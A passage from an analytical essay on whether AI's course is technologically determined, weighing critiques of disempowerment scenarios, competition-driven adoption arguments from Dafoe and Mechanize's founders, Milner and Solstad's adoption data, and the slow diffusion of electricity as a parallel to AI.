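Every scenario leaves out most of what will happen, and an omission is a fault only if including the missing process would change the outcome or its probability. Someone in 1811 who predicted that machines would take over English textile production, but left out the Luddite revolts, would still have been right about the machines. Jedlička himself accepts that the direct impact of these revolts was often short-lived.

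A toy model with invented numbers makes the point more precise. Let *h* be people's influence over their institutions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose competition removes a fixed amount *a* each year, and people win some back by resisting. They need influence in order to resist, and they have little to recover until they have lost some, so let the amount they recover be *b*·*h*(1 − *h*). The yearly change is then

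Δ*h* = *b*·*h*(1 − *h*) − *a*.

With no resistance (*b* = 0), influence falls to zero. With *b* = 0.25 and a yearly loss of *a* = 0.04, it falls from 1 and settles near 0.8, where the yearly recovery equals the loss. But if *a* is 0.07, influence still falls to zero, because resistance can recover at most 0.0625 a year. In that case, a scenario that ignored resistance would predict the right outcome but too early. Even with *a* at 0.04, influence falls to zero if it has already dropped below 0.2 when resistance starts.

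Kulveit and colleagues in effect expect *a* to rise, because they think incentives to adopt AI will strengthen, and *b* to fall, because AI will make protest and strikes less effective. To refute them, Jedlička would have to show that resistance will be strong enough and come early enough. Historical examples of resistance don't show this, particularly when the resisters lost. But Kulveit and colleagues share the burden of proof, and they don't estimate how much resistance would suffice. An estimate would help readers decide whether to join a union or write to a legislator.

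The factual charge remains unproven, but a modest form of the methodological charge holds. Both scenarios would be more useful if they specified how much organised opposition would change the ending.

### The social singularity and warnings that defeat themselves

Writers on AI use "technological singularity" for a threshold, such as an explosive growth of machine intelligence, after which society changes profoundly. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a break in society caused by the *expectation* that this threshold is near. It occurs when people's responses to the prospect of advanced AI become powerful enough to change how companies develop it or governments control it. A social singularity could therefore happen before the technological one, or even if the technological one never happens.

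He allows for several outcomes. A backlash might halt AI development, or governments might ignore the warnings and the technical threshold might arrive anyway. A failed uprising could even strengthen the existing order for decades. He thinks the timing is nearly unpredictable, as it has been for most revolutions, and he accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them.

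It is a good idea to treat expectations as causes themselves. But Jedlička defines the social singularity by its success in redirecting AI, so a large protest movement that failed wouldn't count, and nobody could identify a social singularity until it had worked. The definition also seems to include acceleration. If a government spends heavily on AI because it expects a rival to reach superintelligence first, its expectation has changed the technology's course. This happens throughout *AI 2027*, in which both governments act on what they think is coming. If racing counts as a response, Jedlička's complaint that most scenarios treat the technical and social breaks as a single event is less convincing.

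He notes that predictions of a technological singularity can be self-defeating: by alarming people, they may lead them to prevent it. Such predictions are awkward to judge. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of a disaster is 0.8 if nobody gives a warning, and that people react more strongly the higher the probability *x* that a forecaster announces, so that the actual chance becomes

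*f*(*x*) = 0.8 − 0.6*x*.

If a forecaster announces a 0.8 chance of disaster, people react and the chance falls to 0.32, which makes the forecast look badly wrong. Only an announcement of 0.5 matches the resulting chance, because *f*(0.5) = 0.5. Someone who cared only about preventing the disaster would announce 1, which lowers the chance to 0.2 but is false. The forecaster can stay honest by stating the condition, as in "0.8 if nobody reacts".

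Kulveit and colleagues, whose paper has been charged with determinism, write that it is still possible to intervene and propose ways to do it. If the paper alarms enough people to prevent the outcome it describes, it will have served its purpose, and failing to predict that alarm would not make it deterministic. The AI Futures Project could say much the same about *AI 2027*, since it now campaigns for a slowdown.

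This defence has two limits. First, a warning about what happens if nobody reacts is of little use if somebody is bound to react, and Jedlička can be read as saying that a world without serious opposition is too unlikely to serve as the default. Second, if no disaster comes, anyone who predicted one can claim credit for preventing it, so they ought to be able to point to people who acted differently because of the warning.

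### Determinism in three manifestos

If conditional warnings count as determinism, nearly everyone with strong views on AI is a determinist, which is roughly what Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) found in *The Stories We Govern By*. They chose one text from each of three camps. *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), represented people who fear extinction. The investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* represented accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. The research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represented critics of the industry who focus on present harms.

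They asked the same questions of each text: what future its author wants or fears, who gains and loses, how AI fits into the history of science, and whether people can still change AI's course. They found determinism in all three texts' answers to the last question. MIRI regards disaster as almost certain unless governments coordinate to build an "off switch" for AI development. Andreessen rejects technological determinism in theory, but he treats free markets and new technology as the only way to achieve prosperity. DAIR considers refusing to build something a legitimate choice, but it still expects AI to entrench inequality unless communities resist and power is redistributed.

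But a conditional warning is not a claim of inevitability. A doctor who says that an infection will kill an untreated patient isn't a fatalist about infections. Oldenburg and Papyshev's own summary has the condition in it, since they write that each camp thinks the future is predetermined if "left unchecked". By the test in the opening section, MIRI's view isn't determinism, because the probability of extinction is much lower under one feasible set of institutions than under the others. (MIRI might dispute how feasible it is.)

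They did find that each camp believes in very few remedies. MIRI sees little use in company-level safety rules without a global halt, and Andreessen sees little use in any rules at all. A politician who fully accepted either account would consider only a few policies. That is a legitimate worry, but the accounts are better described as narrow than as deterministic.

The method also has limits, some of which Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge. One manifesto can't represent a whole camp, and people write manifestos to persuade, which encourages them to present stark choices. The researchers set out to examine how the groups portray AI's future as inevitable, so it's not surprising that they found such portrayals. They don't claim to know how these ideas reach policymakers.

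They also find deterministic assumptions in government policy. The EU's AI Act sorts systems into risk categories in advance, and President Biden's 2023 executive order placed duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Both rely on predictions about which systems will be dangerous, just as a speed limit relies on a prediction about which speeds will be. Calling such rules deterministic confuses determinism with predictability.

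Oldenburg and Papyshev propose "pragmatic" governance as an alternative. Governments would run pilot schemes, record the harm that AI causes, compensate people for it and revise the rules as evidence comes in. They consider the objection that some disasters leave nobody to learn from them. American nuclear regulators improved their rules after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima, but Oldenburg and Papyshev accept that there may be no second chance with AI, and they leave the question open. This is their main disagreement with MIRI. Learning from early failures is sensible if they are small and visible, but waiting for evidence is the riskier policy if the first serious failure leaves no chance to recover.

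### Inevitability as a political tool

The political charge is about how a forecast affects the people who hear it, so it can hold even if the forecast is accurate. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, argues that talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI) gives the industry's plans a "veneer of inevitability". The reasoning is that if one company doesn't build AGI, another will, which gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the systems people already use. The institute also objects that the prospect of AGI can override every other concern. For instance, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, has argued that people are badly organised to solve climate change and that more data centres are the better bet, however much energy they use.

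*The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) makes a more personal accusation. O'Sullivan, who lectures at University College Cork, points out that Sam Altman and Elon Musk warn of catastrophe while running companies that build AI. He calls this "politics masked as predictions". He argues that the warnings make these men seem like the only people who understand the danger well enough to manage it, while attention moves away from people whom AI affects now, such as warehouse workers under algorithmic surveillance.

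The AI Now Institute similarly argues that when people outside the industry warn of extinction, their descriptions of AI as immensely powerful advertise it and encourage the idea of a race with China. It says they also reduce the debate to whether AI development should speed up or slow down, which crowds out questions about what AI is for.

Altman's prediction may be correct even if he profits from making it, but his interest is a reason to seek independent evidence. The AI Now Institute also disputes the prediction itself, citing an early-2025 survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up the methods of the time was unlikely to produce AGI. That evidence is old for such a fast-moving field, and the political charge doesn't depend on it. Even if AGI were certain to arrive in 2030, a legislature could decide who may own it, and a company could use the certainty to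 keep that question off the agenda.

Such narratives can attract public money. In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, partly out of fear that Japan would dominate AI. According to the AI Now Institute, the programme failed on its own terms. O'Sullivan's examples also show fear of future AI leading governments to act, which complicates the claim that they do nothing. He observes that Biden's order imposed its strongest duties on the developers of the largest models, and that Britain created a taskforce for extreme risks. Since his complaint is about what governments chose to act on, it is fairer to say that the warnings redirected public choice than that they removed it.

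Neither he nor the AI Now Institute measures whether hearing that AI is inevitable makes people less willing to resist it. Jedlička predicts nearly the opposite, that expecting a technological singularity will bring people onto the streets. Both effects could be real, because people have little reason to organise if they are told AI is coming whatever they do, but a strong one if they are told it is coming unless they stop it. If so, critics should object only to the first message, but they often treat the two as the same.

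Dafoe's broader reply to the fear that describing powerful forces makes people passive is that people who want to shape history need an accurate account of what resists them. In his 2015 paper, as Kulveit and colleagues summarise it, he argued that military and economic competition limits large-scale outcomes, even though anyone may make an uncompetitive choice for a while. For example, a city that wants its hospitals to keep human receptionists can try persuading managers who are replacing them only because they like new technology. If competition from cheaper rivals is forcing the managers to automate, the city needs a rule that binds every hospital, as with the insurers in the previous section.

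That seems right, but some of the forces that people find hard to change consist partly of beliefs. If American officials think that China will build superintelligence whatever the United States does, they have a reason to build it first, and Chinese officials who see them building have a reason to do the same. Each side's belief helps make the other's true, much as in the bank run. An expert who tells both governments that the race is unstoppable may be describing it accurately while also helping to keep it going. An account of these forces therefore has to identify which ones would remain if everyone stopped believing in them.

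## The case that competition fixes the course of technology

Some of the forces behind AI might weaken if people stopped believing in them, but competition probably wouldn't. A freight company whose rivals charge half as much loses customers whatever anyone believes about the future of transport. If firms and states face similar pressure to adopt AI, laws and public opinion might do little more than change when a technology arrives.

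*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that AI able to do entire jobs is certain to arrive, and that the only real choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others to build it. It compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers can only delay the water. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy.

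Their company gains if people accept this. The essay ends with an advertisement for software engineers who want to help "accelerate the inevitable", and an engineer with doubts about the work is more likely to take the job if she thinks somebody else would do it anyway. The argument could still be right, so its premises are worth examining.

### Discovered, not forged

Like Heilbroner, Barnett and colleagues point out that some inventions depend on earlier ones. For example, people could not build telescopes until they could grind lenses. These dependencies form a "tech tree". Barnett and colleagues argue that because nobody designed this tree, people discover technologies rather than forge them.

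They support this with cases of different people inventing the same thing at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process still used to smelt aluminium. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain reportedly ran their first jet engines within a month or so of each other in 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. Bell's was the fifth filing of the day and Gray's the thirty-ninth. Robert Merton, the sociologist who gave the example of the bank run, held that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science and that one-off discoveries are the ones that need explaining.

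They also give an example from AI, estimating from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first existed in about 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe explains why such gaps may be short. Researchers had the basic method for training neural networks long before computing was cheap enough to make it useful. Once computing was cheap, any doctoral student could experiment with the method, so somebody was likely to discover how well it worked.

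Simultaneous invention is good evidence that individual inventors are replaceable. If Bell had taken up another trade, Americans would probably have had telephones at about the same time. But it is much weaker evidence that institutions make no difference, because the rival inventors usually lived under similar ones. Bell and Gray worked in the same country, could read the same science and hoped for the same kind of patent. Finding out whether other institutions would have led to other technology requires comparing societies with different institutions, preferably ones that couldn't copy each other.

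Barnett and colleagues compare the Aztecs and the Spanish, who had developed separately for over 10,000 years by the time Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519. Both had irrigated fields, rectangular street grids, the concept of zero, dyed cotton, money and stone monuments. Both also had a monarch, hereditary nobles, tax officials and a standing army. Barnett and colleagues conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution. They draw a parallel with the camera-like eye, which vertebrates evolved independently of octopuses and squid.

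In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago objects that the comparison leaves out a large difference. (Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI models that serve individual users, so he has a commercial interest too.) The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but didn't use them for transport. A common explanation is that they had no animals suited to pulling carts. Drago replies that people can push a wheelbarrow, and that the Incas had llamas but used them as pack animals. The Maya built raised, paved roads, one over sixty miles long, but had no wheeled traffic.

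This weakens the claim that societies facing the same problem always converge on one efficient solution. It weakens the case for a determinism based on competition less, because no neighbour with carts was putting the Aztecs under pressure. Their way of life ended when a rival arrived from across the ocean, although factors besides technology, such as disease and local allies, also helped the Spanish win.

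The biological parallel does not settle much either. Some eyes evolved convergently, but animals still differ in how many they have, and spiders have eight. Mokyr (2001), an economic historian, also compared the history of technology with Darwinian evolution, and argued that technology is far more contingent than people normally suppose.

### What people can refuse

Societies have restricted some technologies, so proponents of this argument need to explain why AI will be different. Barnett and colleagues accept that Americans nearly ended nuclear power in their country. But people who give up nuclear power can burn coal or gas instead. They think nuclear weapons are a fairer test because nothing else is a good substitute for them, and many countries built and kept them despite international efforts to limit their spread.

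They list other restrictions that failed. Catholic monarchs licensed and censored printers but couldn't stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the American government classed strong encryption as a munition, but its efforts to restrict it collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. Human cloning seems to be an exception, but they argue that it would take decades or even centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage and has been feasible for only about one generation.

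They infer from these cases that people can delay or regulate a technology that offers quick and overwhelming advantages, but can't forgo it. They expect AI to be such a technology, because machines can in principle do any task. They also argue that AI won't be enough if it merely assists people, because somebody who cleans with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. A firm or country that insists on keeping a person involved will therefore fall behind. The essay adds that full automation is desirable because it would bring abundance and medical cures. This is a separate claim, since something inevitable can still be bad.

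Drago objects that nothing could refute this position, because whenever people give up a technology, defenders of the position can decide afterwards that its advantage wasn't decisive. That is a fair criticism of how Barnett and colleagues handle their cases, but the rule itself can be tested if somebody estimates the advantage before looking at what happened. A good counterexample would be a machine that was expected to bring large, quick gains, had no substitute, and went unused for generations in every country able to build it. Even nuclear weapons fit the rule only partly, since nine countries have them and several others could have built them but didn't. Maas, a researcher on AI governance, has collected about 160 candidate cases of deliberate restraint, which a later section discusses.

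Drago's argument about substitutes is better. Barnett and colleagues assume that a technology either has a substitute or doesn't, but people can sometimes create one. Solar power could not compete with coal until governments subsidised it and manufacturers learned to make panels more cheaply by making more of them. Drago wants investors to give similar support to AI that helps people with tasks instead of replacing them. He expects these tools to have more customers than full automation, which would help their makers learn faster.

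This would probably not be enough. If a robot can clean a room unaided, a better vacuum cleaner isn't much of a substitute, however cheap it gets. Dafoe is also cautious about differential technological development, the strategy of advancing safer technologies ahead of dangerous ones. It requires identifying two viable paths and foreseeing the consequences of each. Knowing even one viable next step would be enough to start a very good business, so such knowledge must be scarce. He still considers AI safety research a good bet, and compares it to inventing the seat belt before the car.

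Drago also argues that AI came early because of choices that weren't obviously profitable. Google published its research on the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and OpenAI began as a non-profit organisation with donors who expected no return. Barnett and colleagues can accept this, since they concede that people can hasten or delay a technology. But timing matters more than they suggest, because a delay can change who decides, as with the slower timetable for *AI 2027*, and gives researchers more time to learn how to control the technology.

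### Through the open door

Even if a technology is bound to appear, it doesn't follow that anyone has to use it. The historian Lynn White wrote in *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962) that a new device merely opens a door and does not compel anyone to enter. Dafoe replies that military and economic competition forces people through the door, a thesis he calls military-economic adaptationism.

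It works as follows:

1. A new capability appears, and every group is free to use it or ignore it.
2. One group uses it in a way that makes that group richer or stronger.
3. The group can now undercut its rivals, threaten them or take their resources.
4. The rivals copy it, or they lose ground to groups that have it.

After enough rounds of competition, most surviving groups use the technology, including many whose members would have preferred a world without it. Farming may be an example. Dafoe notes that the typical person's health and welfare probably fell after the agricultural revolution and stayed lower for a very long time. That would be hard to explain if people's goals alone determined the course of history.

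The historian William McNeill made a related argument earlier in *The Pursuit of Power*, which, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Precis* (2016), attributed the acceleration of technology since about 1500 to market competition interacting with military force. The pressure also applies to technologies other than weapons. According to *Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023), the most profound military effects of technology have arguably come from general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer. If AI is another, a government that fears its rivals will want it in factories and offices as well as in the army.

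Dafoe describes several levels of selection. People can decide among themselves what to build, but they need money to keep it going, which exposes them to economic competition. Military competition may not affect them for decades or centuries, but for most of history it eventually did. His thesis placed the natural environment above both, because a society can beat all its rivals and still be unable to sustain itself.

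Competition can also influence people who never experience a defeat. A government can imagine losing a war and reform its economy before anyone attacks, just as aircraft designers use wind tunnels to identify a bad wing without crashing a plane. This makes the thesis harder to test, as Dafoe recognises, because an official who acts on a realistic fear of rivals can look just like one who acts on an ideology of national greatness.

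He therefore looked for a case in which the pressure clearly came from outside, and chose Japan. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who kept the country largely closed for over two centuries, the government gathered the makers of firearms in one place and paid them not to make any. In Dafoe's account, the Japanese eventually forgot how to make them. Then, on 14 July 1853, Commodore Matthew Perry landed at Kurihama with four American warships and a letter from President Millard Fillmore. According to The Diplomat's *Perry in Japan, War in the Pacific and the Rise of China* (2016), Fillmore demanded in the letter that Japan open its ports to trade and accept a consulate.

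Dafoe adds that Perry's steamships moved upwind without sails, and that Perry demonstrated his cannon on the shore and handed out white flags so that the Japanese could ask him to stop. When they asked whether he would bring his ships on his next visit, he said he would bring more. About fifteen years of upheaval followed, ending in the Meiji Restoration. Japan's new rulers then set out to learn all they could about Western industry.

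Japan refused firearms for about two hundred years. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, points out that the sea made this possible, and that a society on the Asian steppe would have had far less freedom to fall behind. So how long a society can refuse a technology depends partly on how easily its rivals can reach it. But Dafoe chose Japan because it is an unusually clear case, so although it illustrates the mechanism well, it is poor evidence of how often the mechanism operates.

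### Two centuries of adoption

Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, tested for the same pressure across nearly 160 countries. They measured the annual growth in each country's use per head of twenty technologies, including railways, telephones, tractors and electricity, between 1820 and 2008, which gave them more than 90,000 observations. They stopped counting a technology once its use began to fall in the country that used it most, so that a country would not appear to be falling behind when it replaced telegrams with telephones.

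They measured competition by how evenly countries share power. A standard index averages each country's share of the world's population, urban population, military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, and energy consumption. If π*ᵢ* is the average share of country *i* and there are *n* countries, then

concentration = √[(Σ π*ᵢ*² − 1/*n*) / (1 − 1/*n*)].

The concentration of power is 0 if every country is equally powerful and 1 if a single country has everything. Milner and Solstad argue that when power is spread more evenly, more countries have a realistic chance of winning a dispute and so are less likely to back down. Governments then have more to fear from falling behind, so they become more willing to overrule the established industries that usually lobby against new technology.

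Concentration averaged about 0.28 in their data. A fall of one standard deviation, to 0.24, was associated with a rise in the rate of adoption from 4.26% to 5.6% a year. At those rates, use per head would double in about 12 years instead of 16. This effect was larger than those they found for democracy, civil war or war between states. When they left out televisions and cash machines, which are of little use against a foreign threat, the relationship became about 20% stronger, as it should if fear of rivals is the cause.

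They also averaged across all countries and technologies to get one figure per year. Concentration alone then accounted for between roughly 20% and 50% of the variation in the worldwide pace of adoption, depending on how they measured it. Past changes in concentration helped predict later changes in adoption, but not the other way round. (This is a Granger test. As they say, it establishes which change tends to come first, not that one causes the other.)

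The measure of power overlaps with what it is supposed to explain, because a country that produces a lot of steel and energy is already using a lot of technology. Milner and Solstad removed steel and energy from the index, and the result held. A harder problem is that the world has only one balance of power at a time, so the 82,567 observations in their main regression share fewer than 200 yearly values of concentration. The larger spikes in concentration came after major conflicts. They controlled for the Cold War and the years after each world war, but two centuries still contain few independent episodes.

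If Milner and Solstad's estimate is about right, competition has greatly affected the speed of adoption. The estimate doesn't show that adoption would have stopped without competition, since technologies also spread in quieter periods. Their theory also complicates the claim that rivalry between two superpowers makes AI unstoppable. When a few countries hold most of the power, they can find it easier to keep a technology from others, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear technology. Milner and Solstad think their theory may apply less well to cutting-edge technology, such as the machines that make advanced computer chips, because states are more likely to restrict its sale.

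### How fast a rival pulls ahead

The pressure to adopt a technology depends on the size of the advantage it gives. Suppose two societies start out equal and one of them grows faster by *d* a year, compounded continuously. After *t* years it is *e*^(*dt*) times the size of the other, so it is twice as large when

*t* = ln 2 / *d* ≈ 0.69 / *d*.

With a gap of 2 percentage points, this takes about 35 years, so the slower society has time to see its rival's mistakes, hold several elections and change course. With a gap of 20 points, it takes about 3.5 years, less than a full term for many parliaments. With a gap of 0.2 points, it takes nearly 350 years, longer than the Tokugawa shoguns kept Japan closed.

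Barnett and colleagues' conclusion therefore depends heavily on their expectation that advanced AI will bring very rapid growth. If AI adds only a percentage point or two to annual growth, a country that wants to keep people in most jobs can probably afford to do so for decades. Their conclusion also requires the extra growth to continue. A technology that raises output by 10% just once leaves the economy of a country that refuses it about 9% smaller than its rival's, and many countries have neighbours whose economies are larger by far more than that.

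A larger advantage can also make determinism true over shorter periods. Dafoe finds the determinists' trends mainly over centuries. This is only because most advantages have taken that long to determine who survives. A big enough advantage could compress what happened to Japan into a few years, and competition would then constrain decisions about AI over the next ten years, even those that looked local and short-term.

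Refusing a technology is also much more costly than regulating it, if the regulation is any good. Suppose AI adds 20 points of growth, and a country adopts it with safeguards that cost 1 point. Compared with a rival that has no safeguards, the cautious country takes 69 years to fall to half the rival's size. A country that rejects AI altogether takes 3.5. If the safeguards cost 10 points, it has about 7 years. So a person could agree with Barnett and colleagues that no country can do without AI and still think that countries have a lot of freedom over how to use it, provided that the safeguards are cheap. (This assumes that the safeguards do nothing for growth. Some might pay for themselves by preventing accidents.)

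### Where the pressure is weak

Falling behind is dangerous only if a larger rival can take advantage of it. Wiblin makes this point to Dafoe using the example of Britain, which has nuclear weapons and fairly friendly neighbours and doesn't plan its cities for fear of a French invasion. Dafoe agrees that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era. He adds that warnings about losing ground to an adversary still have great force in domestic politics. That is true, but such warnings can be politically effective even when they are inaccurate.

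Economic competition may be a fairly recent constraint too. In a later essay, *Technological Determinism Revisited*, Heilbroner restricted his theory to societies in which a capitalist market acts as an "economic force field" that guides technical change. He thought the path of technology was much easier to explain in nineteenth-century America than in ancient China or Rome. The restriction is sensible, but a determinist who uses it can't also count the Aztecs as evidence.

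Others think historians should be slower to set the premodern world aside. In *No True Scotland*, Maas argues that societies have managed with a wider range of technologies than most people would guess. Cahokia, in North America, became a complex, dominant and hierarchical society without writing. The Indus Valley civilisation had cities, trade and a script, but was more egalitarian than the early states of its time. Marshall Islanders made navigational charts out of sticks. A determinist can answer that these weren't proper technological civilisations, but that answer is circular if a proper civilisation means one with writing, monuments and a bureaucracy.

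Maas also warns that survivorship bias may exaggerate how alike the great civilisations were, because stone buildings survive better than wooden ones. In the second century, for example, the Kushan empire built wooden towers between 400 and 700 feet tall in what is now Peshawar, but lightning eventually burned them down. Survivors aren't always the most advanced competitors. At the end of the Bronze Age, established states fell to the Sea Peoples, who lacked much of their technology, and complex supply chains have sometimes made states more vulnerable to environmental shocks. The idea of a "tech tree" can be traced to a 1980 board game, *Civilization*. Sid Meier, who popularised it with a 1991 video game, is said to have put his version together after only cursory research.

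These cases are good evidence that technologies don't have to develop in a single sequence, but weaker evidence about which technologies a country can refuse today, because few premodern societies had rivals that could trade with them, spy on them and attack them from the other side of the world. Maas accepts that recent societies are probably more informative. He objects only to excluding the older ones, and he seems right.

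### What competition selects for

Competition can force a society to respond without determining the response. Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng set out to explain why the arrival of Western powers in the nineteenth century had opposite results in China and Japan. China, which had been centralised for much of its history, gradually disintegrated, whereas Japan rapidly unified and modernised. Both outcomes are consistent with military-economic adaptationism, the view that a society must adapt or lose. But that view leaves open which of the two will happen, and the difference matters a great deal, particularly to the people who live there.

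A society that does adapt still has to decide who will own the technology. By 1853 the Swedish parliament had been rejecting proposals for state-funded railways for over 25 years, and private attempts to build them had failed. As Milner and Solstad describe, after the Crimean War broke out, supporters of the railways began to compare them to fortifications, parliament agreed to pay, and by the early 1870s almost 15% of government revenue went on building them. Fear of foreign powers helps explain when Sweden got its railways, but not why the state built the main lines, since private companies had built an extensive network in Britain.

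Competition sometimes shapes how an industry is organised. Dafoe takes an example from Thomas Hughes, a historian of electricity. Britain long relied on small local power stations, which Hughes thought suited its tradition of local democracy. It moved to a national grid when the pressures of war made the local system too expensive. But ownership could change while the grid stayed much the same. Britain nationalised the electricity industry in the 1940s and privatised it around 1990.

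So competition rules out institutions that make a society much weaker, but does little to determine which of the rest a society chooses. In the notation of the opening section, it narrows P(*I* | *C*), the range of institutions a society is likely to have once the capability exists. It makes an outcome inevitable only if all the remaining institutions lead to it. Showing that every country will have to use AI doesn't establish this, because people could own the AI through shares, a public fund or the state, and some of these arrangements may be about equally productive.

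Mechanize's founders rely on this freedom themselves. Drago quotes an article from early 2025 in which Barnett guessed a one-in-three chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100. A later post from the company argues that most people would nevertheless live very well, because wealth from automation would be widely shared. As evidence, it cites rich countries' existing progressive taxes and welfare programmes, which are institutions that voters and legislators chose.

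Whether such programmes could survive depends on how much they weaken a country. At present, spending on schools and hospitals partly pays for itself because healthy and educated people produce more, so a government that neglected them would also weaken its country. If AI did all the work, that return would largely disappear. A state that supported its citizens generously would then grow more slowly than a harsher rival that invested the same resources in more machines.

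## The gap between what AI can do and what is used

The argument from competition assumes that AI will soon make its users richer or stronger. But a company gains nothing from a capability its staff don't use, and people have usually needed decades to make good use of general-purpose technologies, which keep improving and find uses across the economy. If AI follows that pattern, societies have more time to decide what to do with it than the growth of its capabilities suggests.

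The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, and they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, with people still in control. They reject technological determinism outright.

### Four stages

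Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the invention of AI methods from innovation, in which developers turn those methods into products. Adoption is the decision of a person or organisation to use a product, and diffusion is the wider process by which its use spreads. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, divides diffusion into early adoption and a later stage of adaptation, and gives a measure and some obstacles for each stage:

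| Stage | Example | Measure | Obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps its users | Unreliability, and the last details of a working product |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Time to learn, safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

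The obstacle to invention is the least convincing one. AI researchers did neglect neural networks for decades, but progress has since been rapid even though researchers have crowded around one design. Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion doesn't depend on this obstacle, because they argue that the economic effects would be slow even if methods improved arbitrarily fast.

Unreliability better explains slow progress. The software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and it seemed accurate in the company's own tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet spotted the illness. Testing in realistic conditions takes time, particularly when mistakes can do serious harm. The AI system AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing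 against itself, but self-driving cars took over two decades because developers couldn't safely let unreliable cars practise on public roads.

Benchmarks can hide this problem. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% on the bar exam, but most legal work is unlike answering exam questions. The tasks that would change the profession most if AI could do them, such as preparing legal arguments, are also the hardest to grade.

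People then have to learn to use the product. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only for 0.5–3.5% of working hours. The study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite for this put the gain in labour productivity at 0.125–0.875 percentage points. Those figures imply that an hour of work with AI produced about a quarter more than an hour without it. At that rate, using AI for half of all working hours would raise productivity by 12.5%, even if the AI never improved. (The real gain would probably be smaller, since people tend to start with the tasks where AI helps most.)

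In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor warn against confusing access with use. For example, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users access to "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, but nearly a year later fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. Use rose sharply once ChatGPT began switching to those models automatically. The low use supports the distinction, but the later rise shows that a single product decision can quickly remove some barriers.

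Removing other barriers requires many people to act together. Air traffic controllers still rely on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone involved can see how much it costs to delay replacing it. A better AI model wouldn't by itself get an agency, its suppliers and the airlines to agree on a replacement.

### What factories had to rebuild

The standard historical comparison is the electrification of factories. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, an essay on the work of the economic historian Paul David, reports that only 3% of American homes had electric lighting at the turn of the twentieth century, about 20 years after the invention of the light bulb. It also reports that electric motors supplied under 5% of the power that drove factory machines at the time. David (1990) remarked that an observer in 1900 could have seen dynamos "everywhere but in the productivity statistics".

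Factories of the time had a steam engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. Replacing the engine with an electric motor saved little energy. Many owners then tried "group drive", in which several motors each turned a shorter shaft for a group of machines. This let them add motors to their existing equipment, but the machines still had to stand where the shafts could reach them.

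The large gains came from "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, describe what owners could then change:

- They could put machines in the order in which materials passed through them, on a single floor, so that workers spent less time moving things back and forth.
- They could put up lighter and cheaper buildings, because the walls no longer had to support heavy shafts.
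- They could alter one department without shutting down the whole factory.

Electrification also changed jobs. A fault could now disrupt much of a plant's work, so employers placed more value on reliable, long-serving staff. Workers with separately powered machines had more room to specialise and use their own judgement.

American manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Thirteen of the 14 main industry groups improved faster than in the previous decade, which suggests a common cause. According to Devine (1983), electric motors provided about 78% of the capacity for driving machinery by 1929, 45 years after a factory first used one.

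Many factory owners were probably right to wait, because their steam-powered factories still worked and tearing them down would have lost money. Electricity also did not become much cheaper until after about 1914, when large power stations replaced many generators in individual plants. David and Wright attribute this partly to politics, since electricity companies largely escaped regulation by towns and came under state regulators, which helped them build regional networks.

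Meanwhile, labour had become more expensive. War cut off mass immigration from Europe, and Congress then restricted it by law. After 1920 industrial wages were 50–70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. David and Wright think the productivity surge came from the combination of the new factories and this change in the labour market, two developments with largely separate origins. A prediction based only on what an electric motor could do would have missed the timing of the surge and much of the change in how people worked.

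The same technology can benefit countries to different degrees. Ding and Dafoe compare the British and Russian armed forces. In 1904 Russia was the first to use electronic countermeasures in combat, but its weak electrical industry kept it from taking full advantage of electrification. Russia's electricity production per person didn't reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. A military could buy one impressive device, but it needed many engineers and a lot of equipment to use electricity throughout its operations.

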